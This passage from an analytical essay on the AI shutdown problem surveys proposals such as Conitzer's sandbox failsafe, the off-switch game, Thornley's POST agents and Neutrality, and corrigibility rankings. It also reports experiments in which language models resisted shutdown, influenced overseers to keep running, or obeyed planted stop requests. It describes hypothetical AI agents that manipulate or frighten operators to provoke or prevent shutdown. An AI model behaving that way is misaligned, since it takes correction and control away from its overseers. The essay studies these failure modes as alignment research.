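It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier one would have pressed its button and ended development. The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and says they are meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, progress would have to come without large jumps, the AI would have to pursue the goal as intended, and people would have to heed the warning.

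Conitzer argues that if an AI can manipulate people from inside the inner sandbox, the developers made that sandbox too strong and should add an exit that takes less skill than manipulation. For example, they could set puzzles about what other people know and believe, and let the AI out if it solves them. An AI clever enough to deceive its operators would solve the puzzles first and press the button. Conitzer admits that developers may misjudge whether the puzzles are easier than manipulation.

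This addresses subtle manipulation better than a slow shutdown does, because it gives the AI a quicker way to shut down that involves nobody else. It does less to prevent crude provocation, since an AI doesn't need to understand people well to smash plates or delete files until someone shuts it down.

The developers could specify that only the AI's own press of the button counts, an option Conitzer discusses. The AI would then gain nothing by provoking people into cutting the power. But if people cut the power for their own reasons, the AI would lose both its chance to press the button and its fallback task, so it would again have a reason to resist them.

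Conitzer also worries that the AI would spend all its time looking for a way to get shut down. He thinks developers can set things up so that it soon does better by giving up and working. This requires that enough work can outweigh shutdown, since otherwise even the faintest chance of shutdown would keep the AI searching. If shutdown is worth 100 to the AI and an hour of work is worth 1, it should stop searching once another hour adds less than a 1% chance of success. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. These would also reduce the risk that society comes to depend on a system that finds a way to get shut down years later.

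His concern about developers is harder to answer with a better design. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If it does so without understanding what happened, the failsafe was pointless. After enough repetitions, the company would have an AI that can do dangerous things but still can't reach its button. Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to try again as a benefit of their proposal, whereas Conitzer's theorem holds only if people don't try again.

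### May an AI ask to be stopped?

Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause a press of its shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, on the grounds that it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

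That is a fair criticism of a blanket ban, which would forbid a robot with a faulty arm to warn its owner. But Thorstad's reason applies to an agent that reports a danger, while the manipulation objection is about an agent that creates a danger in order to be stopped. He treats manipulation and deception as separate requirements outside the scope of his paper. Dropping the ban would therefore allow honest warnings, but it would not make it any safer to reward an AI for being stopped.

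### An untried experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained an AI system on a reward for being stopped and then observed how it treated the people who could stop it. The agents that Kostrikov and colleagues described ended their episodes early, but there were no operators they could have provoked. Nobody appears to have tested a prediction by one reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing a button in a simple training world would learn to press it only there.

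Researchers have recently tested whether language models accept being stopped. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small model more likely to choose "stop" over "keep" in invented scenarios by altering its internal activity. The method does not reward the model for being stopped.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and tested seven models 63,000 times. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. They were doing ordinary work and had no incentive to seek a shutdown, so these figures are weak evidence about shutdown-seeking AI. The test also begins only when a request arrives, so it would miss anything an agent did to prevent one. Biyani and colleagues recommend letting agents influence whether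 and when a request is sent. Such a test could also detect an agent trying to provoke a request.

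## Do later proposals remove the motive to cause a press?

The designs described so far make a press valuable to the AI, as a reward, as compensation or as its final goal. In the August 2017 video *Stop Button Solution?*, Miles presented an alternative in which a press has no value of its own. The AI tries to do what people want, is unsure what that is, and treats a press as information that something is wrong. This answers his two objections only if the AI cannot gain by pressing the button or by getting someone else to press it. Later proposals must meet the same condition.

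### A press as information

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this idea. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's score is the value of the outcome to the person, which only the person knows. Switching off scores 0.

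Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected scores are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

A robot that presses its own button gives up the 6 it could expect from waiting. Frightening the person into a press doesn't help, because a frightened person may also stop a good action. If fright makes them do so one time in ten, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 5.4. The robot benefits from a press only when the press prevents a −10, so it does best when the person's decision reflects their honest judgement. Neither of Miles's objections applies to this robot, even though no one has had to balance a reward or define manipulation.

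The result depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Suppose the person in the numerical example makes the right choice with probability x. Waiting is then worth 10x − 4, which beats acting only if x is above 0.6. With these payoffs, a robot that expects its action to be good defers only to someone whose judgement is more reliable than its own. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it defers only if the person is right more than 99% of the time. The incentive to keep the switch working shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

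An unreliable supervisor can also bring back self-pressing. If the action has only a 0.4 chance of being good, acting is worth −2, and waiting for someone who is right half the time is worth −1. Both are worse than switching off, so the robot switches itself off. It does this because it expects its action to do harm, which is different from skipping useful work to collect a reward.

Errors in the robot's model of what people want are more serious. Carey designed the games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* to show this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by working with them.) A robot that gives no probability to the truth can't learn it from a press. If it is wrongly certain that its action is worth +10, it will treat a press as the person's mistake. Carey argued that obedience to a shutdown command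 should depend on something much smaller, such as one verified module, rather than on the whole model being right. A wrong model could also create a motive to cause presses, since a robot that wrongly believed people enjoy pressing its button would have a reason to encourage them.

Neth, a philosopher, raises two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI might not value learning what people want, because the theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Even an AI that does value learning might not be certain that waiting will reveal people's actual preferences.

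The robot also needs a way to verify who is pressing the button. Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files and query results that language models read while working. With no way to check where a request came from, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the most likely to obey planted ones.

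### Leave, Prevent or Cause

If developers could reliably make an AI care about what people want, they would need a stop button much less. Thornley therefore studied agents that might have almost any goal and proved three theorems about them.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can Leave the button alone, Prevent a press or Cause one. If these actions differ only in how likely they make a press, the agent reliably chooses Prevent when it prefers no press and Cause when it prefers a press.

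The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one and, among runs of the same length, prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or counts them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference between the two runs in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the run to end early or to continue.

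The Third Theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A patient agent may also make sacrifices to cause a press if it prefers shutdown to what would otherwise happen. Exact indifference between a press and some future doesn't solve this, because the agent will still make a small sacrifice now to replace the press with a slightly better future, or to replace a slightly worse future with the press.

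Thornley's theorems extend the 2015 theorems beyond agents that maximise expected utility, and give conditions under which an agent acts on an incentive to interfere. They also show that a more patient agent can be more useful but will give up more to control the button.

Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button has the same weakness as the penalties Soares and colleagues considered, because the agent may find a method nobody trained it to avoid. Thornley adds that a large enough opportunity might outweigh the dislike.

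### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers better work to worse among trajectories of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

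Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone may prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. He calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which need different scores.

The tea robot's exact tie at 9 disappears if the tea's value changes slightly. With a preferential gap, the robot would still have no preference between a long life with the tea and a short life without it, even if the tea were worth 900.

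Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. If this applied to the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown, the agent would sometimes resist. Thornley argues that it doesn't apply, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of an early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but early and late shutdowns are both possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between different odds over the same possible lengths, and POST allows it to have a preference.

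Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds among outcomes when it has no preference between them. Suppose a shop gives away ice cream by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours has no reason to bribe the server to favour one. Similarly, a POST agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it won't give up anything to make any length more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

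In the kitchen example, frightening the owner makes a press more likely and reduces the value of the tea from 9 to 8 if the robot keeps running. If the owner presses the button, the robot scores 0 either way. A neutral robot compares the two options separately for each length of time it might run. Honest work is better if the robot keeps running and no worse if it is stopped, so the robot leaves its owner alone. Unlike with a fixed press reward, the odds of being stopped make no difference. The same comparison rules out blocking the button, so Neutrality applies to both causing and preventing a press.

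Neutrality rules out interfering with the button only when interfering has a downside for the robot. If frightening the owner clears the kitchen and speeds up the tea, the robot has a reason to do it, but that reason is the faster tea, not the press. A POST agent can still manipulate people to get its work done.

Neutrality may also discourage honest warnings. Telling the owner about a faulty arm makes a press more likely, but it also takes time, and a neutral robot won't spend time just to be stopped. It would need another reason to give the warning, such as a preference for lives in which it keeps its owner informed.

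### Training a model not to mind

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of training this behaviour. The agent faces the same situation 32 times, can't observe which run lengths it chose before, and earns less for repeating a length. For example, with two lengths available and a discount setting of 0.8, an agent that has chosen the long run twice has its next reward multiplied by 0.8 if it chooses long again and by 1.25 if it chooses short. Since the agent can't keep count, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do the best work it can within that length.

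They first trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Ordinary agents almost always chose to run for the same length of time on a given grid, while agents trained with the new method varied their choice. On new grids, the agents trained with the new method collected 74% of the coins available in the time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents.

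The newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 short scenarios. Each scenario offered good and bad work in a short or a long run. On new tasks, training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing the long run from 99.5% to 49%, and the trained model almost never chose the bad work.

Another 500 scenarios tested whether the models would give something up to influence when they are shut down. In one, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, which would leave a draft scoring 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but doing so lowers the two scores to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised expected score would interfere. A neutral model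 would not, because interfering lowers the score by a point whether shutdown comes early or late.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios where interfering was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The improvement is large, and the training scenarios had not included odds of this kind. But Neutrality requires that the agent never give anything up to interfere, and a model that assigns interfering a 30% probability would still do it nearly a third of the time if it chose according to its probabilities. In a control test where interfering improved the work at each length, Qwen favoured interfering, as the theory predicts. Llama came to avoid it even then, so its lower figure may partly reflect a general tendency not to interfere. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama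 model could influence a human overseer to keep itself running, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

In all 500 scenarios, interfering made a longer run more likely. None gave the model a way to make shutdown happen sooner, so the experiment tested for preventing a press but not for causing one. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) likewise tested recent language models for resistance to shutdown, not for attempts to cause it.

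### Two objections from Thorstad

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once told to. A shutdown request could change an AI's preferences similarly. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason to honour it apart from that evidence.

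This is close to the answer in the off-switch game, and it works for an agent that cares what people want. Such an agent also has no reason to provoke a request, since it would learn nothing about what people want from a request it had provoked. But POST is meant for an agent that doesn't care what people want. Thorstad replies that an AI could fall well short of doing everything people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be true of most such systems, but a stop button is meant for the ones that would go ahead despite the warning.

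The disagreement is then about which property is easier to train. Thornley expects POST to be easier than concern for human wishes, because POST is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared the two.

Thorstad's other objection is that POST agents waste good opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run, but a POST agent chooses at random and averages 50.5 coins. The POST agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare its result with the best possible for the run length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

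Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They chose this measure because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs. Thornley replies that a deployed agent will face uncertain run lengths rather than choose at random between definite ones, and will work like someone who is sure they can't affect when they will be stopped. This answers the coin example but leaves a smaller problem. A neutral agent wouldn't spend even a minute asking for an extra hour that its owner would gladly give it. How much this matters in practice is unknown, because Cullen and colleagues left measuring overall performance to future work.

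### Paying for willingness, or ranking the goals

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which gives an AI a small bonus for being willing to stop, also removes the motive to cause a press. With a bonus of 0.01, the tea robot gets 9.01 for honest work and 8.01 for frightening its owner, and a press adds nothing to either figure. As with Neutrality, the protection disappears if provoking a press doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

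The scheme needs an agent that pursues only its immediate reward, so developers must build the long-term value of each action into that reward. The agent's work will be only as good as their estimates of that value. An agent that looked further ahead would also consider what it would lose by shutting down, and could again have a reason to prevent a press.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single utility function with five, ranked in strict order: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the world and, last, the task. A lower goal matters only when the options tie on every goal above it, so no gain on the task can justify a lie. Nayebi proved that this gives corrigible behaviour in a version of the off-switch game where the agent sees only part of the situation. Nayebi also extended the result to longer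 tasks, with a bound on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly.

The ranking discourages the agent from provoking a press only if obeying "carry on" earns as much reward as obeying "stop". The agent then has no reason to seek a stop order, and provoking one would violate its other goals, because tricking the owner is untruthful and smashing plates is not low impact. If only obeying "stop" is rewarded, the agent will lie or smash plates to get a press, because deference ranks above truthfulness and low impact.

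A strict ranking would also make the agent give up its whole task for the smallest improvement in access to its off switch, which is the problem Soares and colleagues saw in putting stoppability above everything else. Ranking low impact above the task could likewise make the agent refuse useful work that changes the world a great deal.
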